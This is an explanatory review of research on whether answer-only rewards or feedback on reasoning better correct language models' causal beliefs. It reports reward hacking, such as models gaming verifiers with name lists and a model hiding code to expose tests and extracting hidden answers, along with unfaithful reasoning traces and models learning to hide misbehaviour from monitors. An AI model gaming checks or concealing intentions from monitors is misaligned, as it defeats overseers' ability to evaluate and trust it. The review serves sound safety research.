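Supervised training penalises any departure from the given text, while a reward can score whatever graph the model produces. *CauSight* (2025) describes a model that looks at an image and identifies the causal relations in it. After training on synthetic examples of reasoning, the model goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

R = λ_r × Recall + λ_p × Precision + λ_f × Format

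Recall and precision compare the model's graph with the true one, and the λs are weights. The researchers added this stage because imitation had taught the model to copy existing reasoning paths but not to generalise well beyond them.

This is formally still a reward for the final answer, because the model's task is to produce a graph and the reasoning before the graph doesn't affect the reward. Unlike most answer rewards, it scores the causal structure itself. It could have the same weakness as Jaccard overlap. If recall and precision each have a weight of one half and we ignore format, a warehouse graph with both of the dock's arrows plus the false one from colour to falls earns 0.83, while a graph with only the arrow from dock to falls earns 0.75. The correct graph still earns the highest reward, so this matters only if training stalls before reaching it.

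### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares an answer reward with feedback on reasoning by training the same model on the same causal questions with equal data and compute. Li and colleagues come closest, but their answer-only condition is supervised and their other condition adds several things at once. Somebody may have run this comparison elsewhere, but without it, claims that either signal is better at correcting causal beliefs in training rest on indirect evidence.

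An experiment to settle the question could use simulators like those in CauSim but, unlike CauSim, should leave the causal graph out of the questions. Each question would describe a situation and include a clue to its causal structure, such as records broken down by area or the result of a small trial. Without a clue, training would only teach the model which answer was more common. In some situations, the obvious correlation should reflect a real effect.

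All versions of the model would start from the same weights and receive the same questions and answer reward. One would receive nothing else. Others would also get labels on their reasoning steps, a written critique, or a reward for the correct graph. Whoever writes the labels and critiques would see the simulator's true graph, so that the quality of this feedback doesn't depend on a critic's guesses. Another version should receive critiques of equal length about something other than causes.

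Equal compute is harder to arrange than equal data. With the 7B model, Lu and colleagues' RLVR runs used 7,500 updates, each with 8 questions and 32 answers per question. That is 1.92 million answers to a set of 8,000 questions, whereas Li and colleagues' full training set had 25,368 causal examples. A fair comparison would count every word the model and its critic generate, and would let the answer-only version use the critic's share on more questions.

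The experiment should also vary how often the correlational shortcut gives the wrong answer in training, for example on 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% of questions. At 0%, theory predicts that only feedback on the reasoning can correct the shortcut. At 50%, the answer reward should correct it too, so the experiment would test how much sooner the other signals do so. If the versions with feedback on reasoning still did better at 50% after long training, that would be evidence for an advantage the theory doesn't predict.

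The test questions would cover new interventions in new situations, with no feedback and no instruction to draw a graph. Detecting a difference between 75% and 80% accuracy with 80% power requires about 1,100 questions for each version. Each version would also need several training runs, because two runs with the same signal can differ by a few points.

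## Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning

Step labels and critiques cost money, and how much they can improve on rewarding answers alone depends on how often those rewards go to flawed reasoning. A short calculation gives a rough estimate.

Suppose that a share s of a model's reasoning traces is sound, and that these always end in the right answer. The rest are flawed, but they still end in the right answer with probability g. The flawed share of the rewarded traces is then

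(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If 40% of a model's reasoning traces are sound and sound traces always reach the correct answer, then on a yes-or-no question that flawed reasoning gets right half the time, flawed traces make up 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of the rewarded ones. If flawed reasoning gets the answer right only 1% of the time, the share falls to 0.006/0.406, or 1.5%. The share is higher on harder problems. When only 1% of traces are sound, flawed traces with the same 1% success rate make up about half of the rewarded ones.

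The value of g isn't simply one divided by the number of possible answers. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write it as

g = (1 − λ)c + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and c is the model's tendency to pick the right option for some other bad reason, such as the wrong options looking absurd. On a yes-or-no causal question, c can be anything. On CausalT5K, where every answer is "no", reasoning from a correlation to "yes" never earns a reward (g = 0), while a habit of rejecting all causal claims always does (g = 1).

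Guo and colleagues tested how much the wrong options matter by training models with RLVR on exam questions cut down to two options, then testing them on ten-option versions. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% when the wrong option in training was the one it was least likely to choose, and 47.0% when it was the most tempting one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.4% and 53.2%. A randomly chosen wrong option did nearly as well as the most tempting one, so the main lesson is to avoid options that are easy to eliminate. The study scored only answers and didn't count flawed traces. In the warehouse, a question about the fall rate after painting every shelf blue should offer 0.16 next to the correct 0.4, because a model relying on the correlation would choose 0.16.

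### Judges that choose between two responses

Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found the contrast expected from this arithmetic. They studied models that read two responses to a request, write a critique and name the better response. Developers often train such models by rewarding them for naming the response that people preferred, which is a two-way choice.

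Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26.1% of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 33.6%, and a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters for 44.2%. The researchers describe such mismatches as extremely rare on MATH-500, where answers are hard to guess.

The researchers measured soundness differently in the two cases. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution. For the two-way choices, it compared the main points of each critique with those of a critique written by a person, so a "flawed" critique may be true but trivial, or may raise a good point that the person missed. This comparison matched the researchers' own labels on 45 of the 49 examples they had labelled, whereas Gemini's direct judgements of whether a critique was sound matched on only 36. For the 26.1% figure, Gemini was also assessing its own critiques.

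Even so, the rates are roughly what guessing would produce. If a model had a 50% chance of choosing correctly whenever its critique was flawed, it would make about as many lucky right choices as wrong ones, so we can estimate the lucky ones by counting the wrong ones. Gemini chose correctly 82.1% of the time on this data set, so we would expect luck to explain 17.9/82.1, or 22%, of its right choices, fairly close to the measured 26%. For Claude, the estimate is 24% and the measured rate is 34%.

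The researchers then trained a judge with a bonus for critiques that matched the human one, given only when its choice was also right. They report that its average score on seven tests was 3.2 points higher than with a reward for the choice alone. But the seven scores in their table average 63.4%, not the printed 64.8%, which puts the gain closer to 1.9 points.

### Audits of correct solutions in mathematics

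Uesato and colleagues found many flawed solutions with correct answers on school math problems, and later audits looked at harder problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu Wang, Nan Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read Llama and Qwen models' solutions with correct answers step by step. The annotators looked for logical errors, miscalculations, misunderstood concepts and missing essential steps, but could ignore slips that didn't affect the answer. One solution estimated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 at about 3.318, when it is about 3.847, and still reached the right answer.

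The flawed share rose with the difficulty of the test, as the formula predicts. It also depended on the model's training. On AIME, the share was higher for a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters than for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion that specialised in mathematics. Generating more solutions and picking the best didn't fix this. The distortion was worst for *Pass@N*, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts reaches the right answer, since every attempt is another chance to reach it by flawed reasoning.

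*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a rate as high as 51.8% for olympiad problems. Both that figure and the audit concern models from 2024. The audit's category of jumps also includes solutions that give an answer with hardly any working. These solutions are missing reasoning, but that doesn't show that the model believes something false.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a model trained on answer rewards. They sorted its solutions that had correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types. In one type, the *miracle step*, the reasoning goes off track and the model then suddenly gives the correct answer without deriving it.

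To find out where these results come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the test, these included the right answer for 33–73% of problems. A random pick of 64 from AIME's thousand possible answers would include it 6.4% of the time. The rate was 83% for problems where the model had produced a miracle step, against 63% for those with other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Something similar could easily happen with causal questions, because a model that has read many times that ice cream doesn't cause drowning can correctly answer whether it does, whatever reasoning it gives.

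Newer and larger models made these errors too. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. The researchers chose these questions because they tended to produce such errors, so these rates don't measure how often the models make them in general.

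### Rewarding the reasoning with a rubric

Mang and colleagues then tried rewarding the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a *rubric*, or marking scheme, for each training problem. A rubric might require a solution to prove a pattern in general, not just for a few cases. A small model learned to mark solutions against these rubrics from 0 to 10, and its mark replaced the reward based on the answer. They otherwise trained the learner, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, as before.

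| Flaw behind a right answer | Example | After answer rewards | After rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | "x = 1003" appears after confused working | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 67 | 118 |

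The model trained on rubrics also got more answers right. It made more irrelevant errors, which the researchers attribute to its longer and more detailed solutions. This seems plausible, and an error that doesn't affect the answer is less worrying than an answer with no derivation.

The headline result is that the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from about 8 of the 30 problems to about 19. Gemini judged which solutions were sound. It generally agreed with human experts and showed no preference for the rubric-trained model, but with so many attempts, even rare mistakes can inflate the result. If Gemini wrongly passed 1% of flawed solutions, a problem with 200 solutions that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning would have an 87% chance of counting as properly solved. The drop in miracle steps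 is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a single verdict.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rubrics. Gemini, a much stronger model than the learner, supplied both the rubrics and the marks used to train the small marker. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the value of the format from that of Gemini's knowledge. Among the correct answers to which the small marker gave full marks, 17.6% had flawed reasoning. It still detected flawed solutions much better than an existing process reward model, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.69 against 0.38.

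A rubric for the warehouse question could require the model to ask what else differs between red and blue shelves before it predicts the effect of paint. This would reward the general habit of looking for other differences, even if whoever wrote the rubric knew nothing about the dock.

Reasoning scores can also help without serving as the reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model to choose training examples, keeping right answers with highly rated steps and wrong answers with poorly rated steps. They report better answers and better reasoning than with standard RLVR. Selecting examples this way avoids some of the instability that comes from optimising step scores directly.

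### The case that answer rewards favour sound reasoning

All these audits count flawed traces among the rewarded ones. Even when that count is high, training may still make flawed reasoning less common, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that it usually does.

Suppose that sound traces reach the right answer with probability α, flawed traces do so with probability β, and a share p of traces is sound. GRPO measures each reward against its group's average, here in units of the standard deviation σ. With a large group, the average results are

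Sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

Flawed traces: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the update favours sound traces and penalises flawed ones on average. In the yes-or-no example, p = 0.4, α = 1 and β = 0.5, so the average reward is 0.7 and σ is about 0.46. Sound traces score +0.65 on average and flawed ones −0.44. Flawed traces receive 43% of the rewards, but training still makes them less common because they earn rewards less often than sound ones.

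But the theorem concerns flawed traces as a group. If half of them use a shortcut that always works and the other half are always wrong, β is still 0.5 and the group's average is still −0.44, yet each shortcut trace scores +0.65, the same as a sound one. Training on this reward removes the errors that produce wrong answers but not the false belief that produces right ones. This is the entrenchment that Chang and Geng worry about, and it is compatible with Wen's theorem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce a bias that happens to produce right answers.

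Earlier researchers had found that an untrained model often matches its RLVR-trained version when both get enough attempts, which suggested that RLVR adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the untrained model's correct answers are lucky. To compare the two models, they proposed *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought (its written reasoning) are correct. Suppose three of four attempts have the right answer, but only one of those three also has correct reasoning. Any two attempts will include a right answer, so Pass@2, which checks only answers, is 100%. Only three of the six possible pairs include the attempt with correct reasoning, so CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

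On AIME 2024 and 2025, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed its untrained version on this measure, even when each had 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests and absent on Minerva, which has many physics problems. In a separate training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning began rising almost immediately. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions were still flawed. Rewarding correct answers can't remove those flaws, because nearly all the solutions now earn the same reward.

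A model with 8 billion parameters judged whether the reasoning was sound. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. The trained model kept its lead even when a solution had to pass every check, so random mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain the lead, though mistakes it repeats every time still could. The trained model might also have learned to write more convincingly. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that RLVR made solutions to school problems more consistent from step to step, but warned that this does not prove they are valid.

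Results from other tasks are less favourable to Wen's view:

- *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained models on questions that combine text and images. RLVR raised the share of right answers, but the share that were right and consistent with their reasoning stayed where it was, at 47.4%. A reward that also ranked the reasoning of the right answers brought it to 54.7%.
- In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a pure answer reward made models worse than before training at *abductive* problems, which involve reasoning from observations back to an explanation. Moving 20% of the reward's weight to matching a correct trace repaired the damage.
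- *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) asked whether another model could work out the answer from the trace. On 17 tasks, this became harder after RLVR.

The abductive result is the most relevant here, because identifying a confounder also means reasoning back from a pattern to its cause. But these were artificial logic problems. Part of the disagreement may be due to the size of α − β, which is probably larger on AIME than on tasks with few possible answers.

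Training may also change what a model writes while leaving its internal processing much the same. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined a model with 1 billion parameters at 13 points during its training on arithmetic. Its accuracy on first attempts rose by 3.3 points, but its internal representation of an arithmetic error in the middle of a solution didn't change. Training did have a clear effect at the point where the model produces its output. Because the study covered one small model and one kind of error, it only hints that rewarding correct answers can improve a model's answers without changing the underlying belief.

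### Guesses, shortcuts and cheating

Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for lucky guesses, shortcuts that work only under the training conditions, and outright cheating. These need different remedies, and only some involve a wrong causal belief.

| | Example | Wrong causal belief? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | The model has no idea why packages fall, and says that repainting won't help | Not necessarily | More questions, or questions with more possible answers |
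| Shortcut | The model blames red paint, and in every training question the red shelves are by the dock | Often | A warehouse with its red shelves elsewhere |
| Cheating | The model finds the answer key and copies it | No | Inspecting how it got the answer |

When a model guesses, it may invent a cause to justify its answer, and if the guess is correct, the reward strengthens its belief in that cause too. Over many questions this effect tends to cancel out, because the same invented cause will also lead to wrong answers. The effect of rewarding a shortcut doesn't cancel out as long as the training conditions stay the same, so shortcuts are the main concern for causal beliefs.

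Some shortcuts contain no false belief. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of toy trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. A simple checker accepts such a list because it labels every train in the question correctly, but the list contains no claim about what distinguishes the trains.

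Helff and colleagues exposed these lists of names by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, since only a real rule still works after the change. The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, produced such lists, while the models trained without it produced none. GPT-5-mini produced 0 with low reasoning effort, 32 with medium and 84 with high. Some lists were disguised as rules, for example by defining an eastbound train as one that has any of several named cars.

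Only 40 of the lists came from the easier half of the tasks, while 458 came from the harder half. We would expect this split if models resorted to listing when they couldn't find the rule, so the researchers' claim that listing isn't a failure of understanding is open to doubt.

In a controlled experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model with different checkers. The copy with the simple checker wrote lists increasingly often during training, while the copy whose checker renamed the trains hardly did so. Both checkers looked only at the final output, so a better outcome reward was enough to nearly eliminate this shortcut without any feedback on reasoning.

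Cheating is different because it usually requires *correct* beliefs about what determines the score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one software task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

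METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
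| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

Scoring only the results would have put the model's time horizon at least 24 times higher than counting cheating as failure. Better causal beliefs about the software wouldn't stop the cheating, and might make the model better at it. Feedback on the model's reasoning could penalise a stated plan to cheat, but the model might then learn to leave the plan out of its trace. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's reasoning, because doing so would pressure the model to conceal its intentions.

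## Whether the written reasoning shows the belief

Step labels, rubrics and critiques are all feedback on the text of a model's reasoning trace. Their value therefore depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which the trace reflects what produced the answer. If a model can leave a plan to cheat out of its trace, it can also leave out a false causal belief, and feedback on the trace will then miss that belief.

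"Causal" has two senses here. A model's causal beliefs are about the world, such as whether red paint makes packages fall. Its trace has causal influence if a different trace would have led to a different answer. One model might reason that red shelves make packages fall and recommend repainting because of that reasoning. Its belief is false, but its trace strongly influences its answer. Another model might have read many times that a coat of paint doesn't fix safety problems, settle on "no" immediately, and then write an excellent and true paragraph about the dock that has no influence on its answer. A labeller would give that paragraph full marks, and so reward reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on.

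In the second model, the trace and the answer are correlated because an early hunch produces both, just as the dock in the warehouse produces both red shelves and falls. Someone who only reads traces can't distinguish this from a trace that produces the answer. To find out, they have to intervene on the trace.

### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced several such interventions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In *early answering*, the experimenter cuts the trace short at various points and makes the model answer from what is left. In *adding mistakes*, the experimenter puts an error into one step and lets the model continue. A third test replaces the whole trace with meaningless filler of the same length. Other researchers have since replaced the trace with reasoning that supports a different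 answer.

Suppose a model's trace about the warehouse includes the step "most red shelves are by the dock", and the model concludes that repainting won't help. We could change the step to "red and blue shelves are spread evenly through the building". A model that relies on its trace should now be more inclined to blame the paint. If its answer doesn't change, it may be ignoring the trace, or it may have noticed that the new sentence contradicts the question. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because cutting a trace short removes information the model may need, and filler or random text may confuse it.

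Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), added a hint to the question instead. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint, and often it didn't. Unlike cutting or altering the trace, this test can detect an influence that the trace leaves out.

### What answer rewards do to the trace's influence

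*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* describes a finer version of early answering. The researchers stopped the trace after each token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probability p_k that the model gave to the answer it would eventually choose. They compared this with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens, and averaged the differences:

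CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

CIR stands for "causal importance of reasoning". JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.9 throughout the trace, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, each cut in the first half contributes 0.53 (using base-2 logarithms), and CIR is about 0.27.

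The researchers used RLVR to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On puzzles where the trace ended up with little influence, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. The model had learned from the reward to solve these puzzles without depending on what it wrote.

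Having the model imitate a small set of good traces before RLVR raised CIR, and RLVR then raised it further. Adding a bonus for CIR to the answer reward also raised it without lowering accuracy, but the same kind of bonus gave much worse results in a later experiment with a different model.

### The structure linking question, reasoning and answer

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, view RLVR more favourably. They used two interventions to infer what causes a model's answers. One replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning. The other kept the reasoning fixed but added a remark to the question, such as "I think the answer is 12", where 12 is wrong. If an intervention significantly lowered accuracy, they counted whatever they had changed as a cause of the answer.

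| Random reasoning lowers accuracy | A suggested wrong answer lowers accuracy | Inferred structure | How Fu and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Chain | The answer comes from the reasoning, which is the ideal |
| No | Yes | Common cause | The reasoning explains an answer the model already had |
| Yes | Yes | Full connection | A mixture of the two |
| No | No | Isolation | The model has memorised the answer |

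GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers fell from 81.6% to 4.0% when it was given random reasoning, so it needed the written steps. On school word problems, its accuracy barely changed (94.6% to 93.2%), and Fu and colleagues classify this as isolation. GPT-4 may have memorised the answers, or it may have solved the problems without needing to write anything down.

They then compared models on six tasks in mathematics and logic. Three models had learned by *distillation*, which trains a model to reproduce the reasoning traces of a stronger one. Each had the ideal structure on three tasks, the same number as an ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B, which learned almost entirely through RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1, which learned through both RLVR and distillation, each had it on five. Training on answer rewards seems to produce the ideal structure more often than training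 on copied reasoning, although these models differ in more than their training signal.

Fu and colleagues isolated the effect of RLVR by training two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The "base" version had previously been trained only to predict text, while the "instruct" version had also been trained to follow instructions. The effects below are shares of the largest possible drop in accuracy, averaged over the six tasks.

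| Model | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of a suggested answer | Tasks with the ideal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before RLVR | 41% | 56% | 0 |
| Base, after RLVR | 65% | 15% | 2 |
| Instruct, before RLVR | 61% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Instruct, after RLVR | 59% | 5.5% | 4 |

The base model became much harder to sway with a suggested answer, and its own reasoning had more effect on its answers, mainly in arithmetic. The instruct model went from one ideal task to four, but the averages behind that increase hardly changed. On one logic test, the effect of a suggested answer fell from 3.1% to 1.9%, which made it statistically insignificant and changed the task's classification from "full connection" to "chain". On addition, the same effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

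This makes the disagreement with the CIR results smaller than it first appears. The CIR experiments also started from instruct models, and neither study shows that RLVR reliably increases the trace's influence in such models. Fu and colleagues' results are better evidence that RLVR makes a model less suggestible.

Both studies used mathematics, logic and puzzles, so we don't know how much traces influence answers to causal questions. Traces may well have little influence when the question is familiar and has a yes-or-no answer, because the model doesn't need to work anything out.

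### Rewarding the trace's influence

If rewarding answers doesn't reliably make the reasoning trace influence the answer, developers could reward that influence directly. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this and found that the obvious ones fail.

Training can give a model a bonus whenever cutting its trace short changes its answer. The model can earn this bonus by reasoning better, or by putting so little useful information in the trace that its answer is close to a guess, which changes easily. With this bonus, the average trace shrank from 1,890 tokens to 350, and only 27% of traces explicitly derived the final answer. A CIR bonus had similar effects.

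Giving a model a bonus for changing its answer after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning creates a different problem, because a model that notices and corrects the mistake loses the bonus. With this reward, the share of traces containing self-correction words such as "wait" fell from 18% to 12%. On one number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

Yu and colleagues instead shuffle the steps of a trace, which keeps the content of each step intact. They measure how probable the model's answer is after the original trace and after two shuffled versions:

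F = ℓ(original) − average ℓ(shuffled)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. A high F means that shuffling makes the answer less likely. The program adjusts the reward only for correct answers. It ranks the correct answers to the same problem by F and adds between −0.3 and +0.3 to the usual reward of 1. With five correct answers, the adjustments are −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The lowest-ranked correct answer still earns 0.7, so a correct answer with a poor trace earns more than a wrong answer.

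They trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. The accuracy figures below come from their larger test, which had 2,500 problems.

| Added to the answer reward | Accuracy on new puzzles | Average trace length (tokens) | Acknowledged hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 1,331 | 20.2% |
| Nothing | 43.6% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
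| Early answering | 34.3% | 350 | 4.8% |
| CIR | 35.4% | 316 | 10.7% |
| Adding mistakes | 41.9% | 754 | 16.1% |
| CRoS | 44.9% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

Yu and colleagues' main comparison, 46.8% for CRoS against 41.8% for answer rewards alone, comes from a test with 500 problems. In the larger test, CRoS led by only 1.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. It also did better with a 12-billion-parameter model and with two other sets of training puzzles, by between 0.2 and 5.8 points, so the gain is probably real but modest.

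The improvement in disclosing hints is larger. In one example, the task was to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, and "metadata" gave the wrong answer, 0.24609375. The model trained on inserted mistakes wrote out the right multiplication but gave 0.24609375 as the result. The CRoS model calculated the correct value, 0.234375, noted that the metadata had a different answer, and adopted that answer anyway. Under a stricter check that required the trace to mention where the hint came from, CRoS still scored higher than answer rewards, 26.0% to 13.3%.

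However, the CRoS model also gave in to hints more often. Its sycophancy score was 0.218, compared with 0.139 after answer rewards alone and 0.106 before training. If we read these scores as the share of answers that switched to the hint, we can estimate how often a model switched without acknowledging it. For CRoS, that is 0.218 × 0.66, or about 14%, compared with 11% for answer rewards alone. These estimates are rough because the scores average over different kinds of hint, but they suggest that hidden influence didn't fall even though disclosure rose. The CRoS model was also less likely to decline questions that had no answer.

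Shuffling has weaknesses as a measure of influence. "Most red shelves are by the dock" and "packages fall more often by the dock" can come in either order, so a sound explanation of a confounder may still work after shuffling and get a low score. The program also calculates F with a frozen copy of the untrained model, so the score measures how much the order of the steps matters to that copy, which may differ from what influences the model being trained.

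Yu and colleagues argue that shuffling is less sensitive than the other measures to the mere presence of information. They inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points in the trace. The shuffling score, CRoS, ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, while the score for adding mistakes ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. But the scores are on different scales, and CRoS varied by a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.5 for adding mistakes, so this comparison doesn't favour CRoS.

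### The objection to grading reasoning

The main objection to rewarding reasoning is that a model may learn to write what the grader approves of without changing how it reaches its answers. Developers have found that models trained this way can learn to leave signs of misbehavior out of their written reasoning and still misbehave.

Safety researchers want traces to stay informative because they use them to watch for such behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that traces may reveal things that training penalises in a model's outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. If training also penalises these things in the trace, the trace may no longer reveal them.

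The same could happen with a causal belief, though the pressure depends on the training questions. If a shortcut gives the right answer to every question, a model that uses it while writing about common causes earns both the answer reward and the step reward, so neither reward discourages the shortcut. If the shortcut often gives wrong answers, writing better reasoning won't make up for the lost answer rewards. Step rewards are therefore least trustworthy on questions where true and false beliefs earn the same answer reward, which is where, according to the theory, they are most needed.

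Current models may not be very good at keeping a belief out of their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents this limited control as reassuring for safety. But the result applies to current models, and training that rewards particular kinds of reasoning could give a model practice at controlling its reasoning.

### What developers do

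OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Applied strictly, this rules out rewards from process reward models, rubrics for the reasoning, and CRoS, because they all read the reasoning. It still allows a reward on a causal graph that the model gives as part of its final answer.

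Developers don't always manage to follow such a rule. OpenAI reported that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. It looked for damage to *monitorability*, meaning how well someone watching a model can predict its behaviour, and argued that there was none. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The review also reports that Anthropic had accidentally graded reasoning while training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that Anthropic meant to avoid it too.

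OpenAI is less concerned about rewards that depend only on the answer. Its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the current scale doesn't appear to make the company's models meaningfully harder to monitor, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November 2026 OpenAI was measuring monitorability both during training and before release.

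A reasoning trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful. A monitor only has to predict the behaviour it is looking for, and a trace can reveal a plan to cheat even if it gives a poor account of everything else. Correcting a causal belief requires the trace to reflect the particular inference that produced the answer. OpenAI's results are encouraging for monitoring, but they don't establish that a critic can find a false belief by reading the trace.

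### Correcting beliefs without rewarding the trace

One way to avoid the objection is to give critiques in conversation without changing the weights, as Chang and Geng do. The model then gets no training in how to please the critic, so its traces stay as informative as they were. However, somebody has to keep supplying critiques, and a critic who responds to an unfaithful trace may argue against a reason the model never used. The model may also echo a critique without changing its answer, though no reward reinforces that habit.

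Another option is to reward consistency across answers, as Hüyük and colleagues did. This reward doesn't depend on the written reasoning, so a model can't earn it just by wording its reasoning well. However, somebody must know the counterfactual answers, and training may damage the model's answers about other effects of the same cause.

Researchers can also test a model's beliefs through its behaviour, without reading its written reasoning. Fu and colleagues took 500 mathematics problems and added one or two irrelevant numbers to each. For example, a problem about a function of x might also state that a = 7 and b = −5. A model that understands the problem should ignore these numbers, so the drop in accuracy shows how much it relies on superficial patterns. After 2,000 steps of RLVR, the instruct model's relative drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to about 17%.

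They also used this test to compare RLVR with distillation in a more controlled way, training the same base model by each method on the same data set. The distilled version, which was trained to copy good reasoning, scored higher than the RLVR version on the original problems but was less robust, scoring lower on those with irrelevant numbers. Across stages of RLVR training, models with more "ideal" structures also tended to show smaller drops (a correlation of −0.68, p = 0.065), so the two kinds of test agree, though weakly.

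An equivalent test for the warehouse would change an irrelevant detail, such as the brand of the shelves, and check that the model's prediction stays the same. Moving the red shelves to the quiet area would then reveal a model that treats the paint as the cause, even if it writes well about common causes.

Behavioural tests avoid the objection because they don't grade a model's prose. They need many new questions with reliable answers, and a failed test shows that something is wrong but not which step is faulty. If a developer starts rewarding success on the tests, they become outcome-based training, and the developer then needs new questions to check the result. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, and The Indian Express reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models do this.
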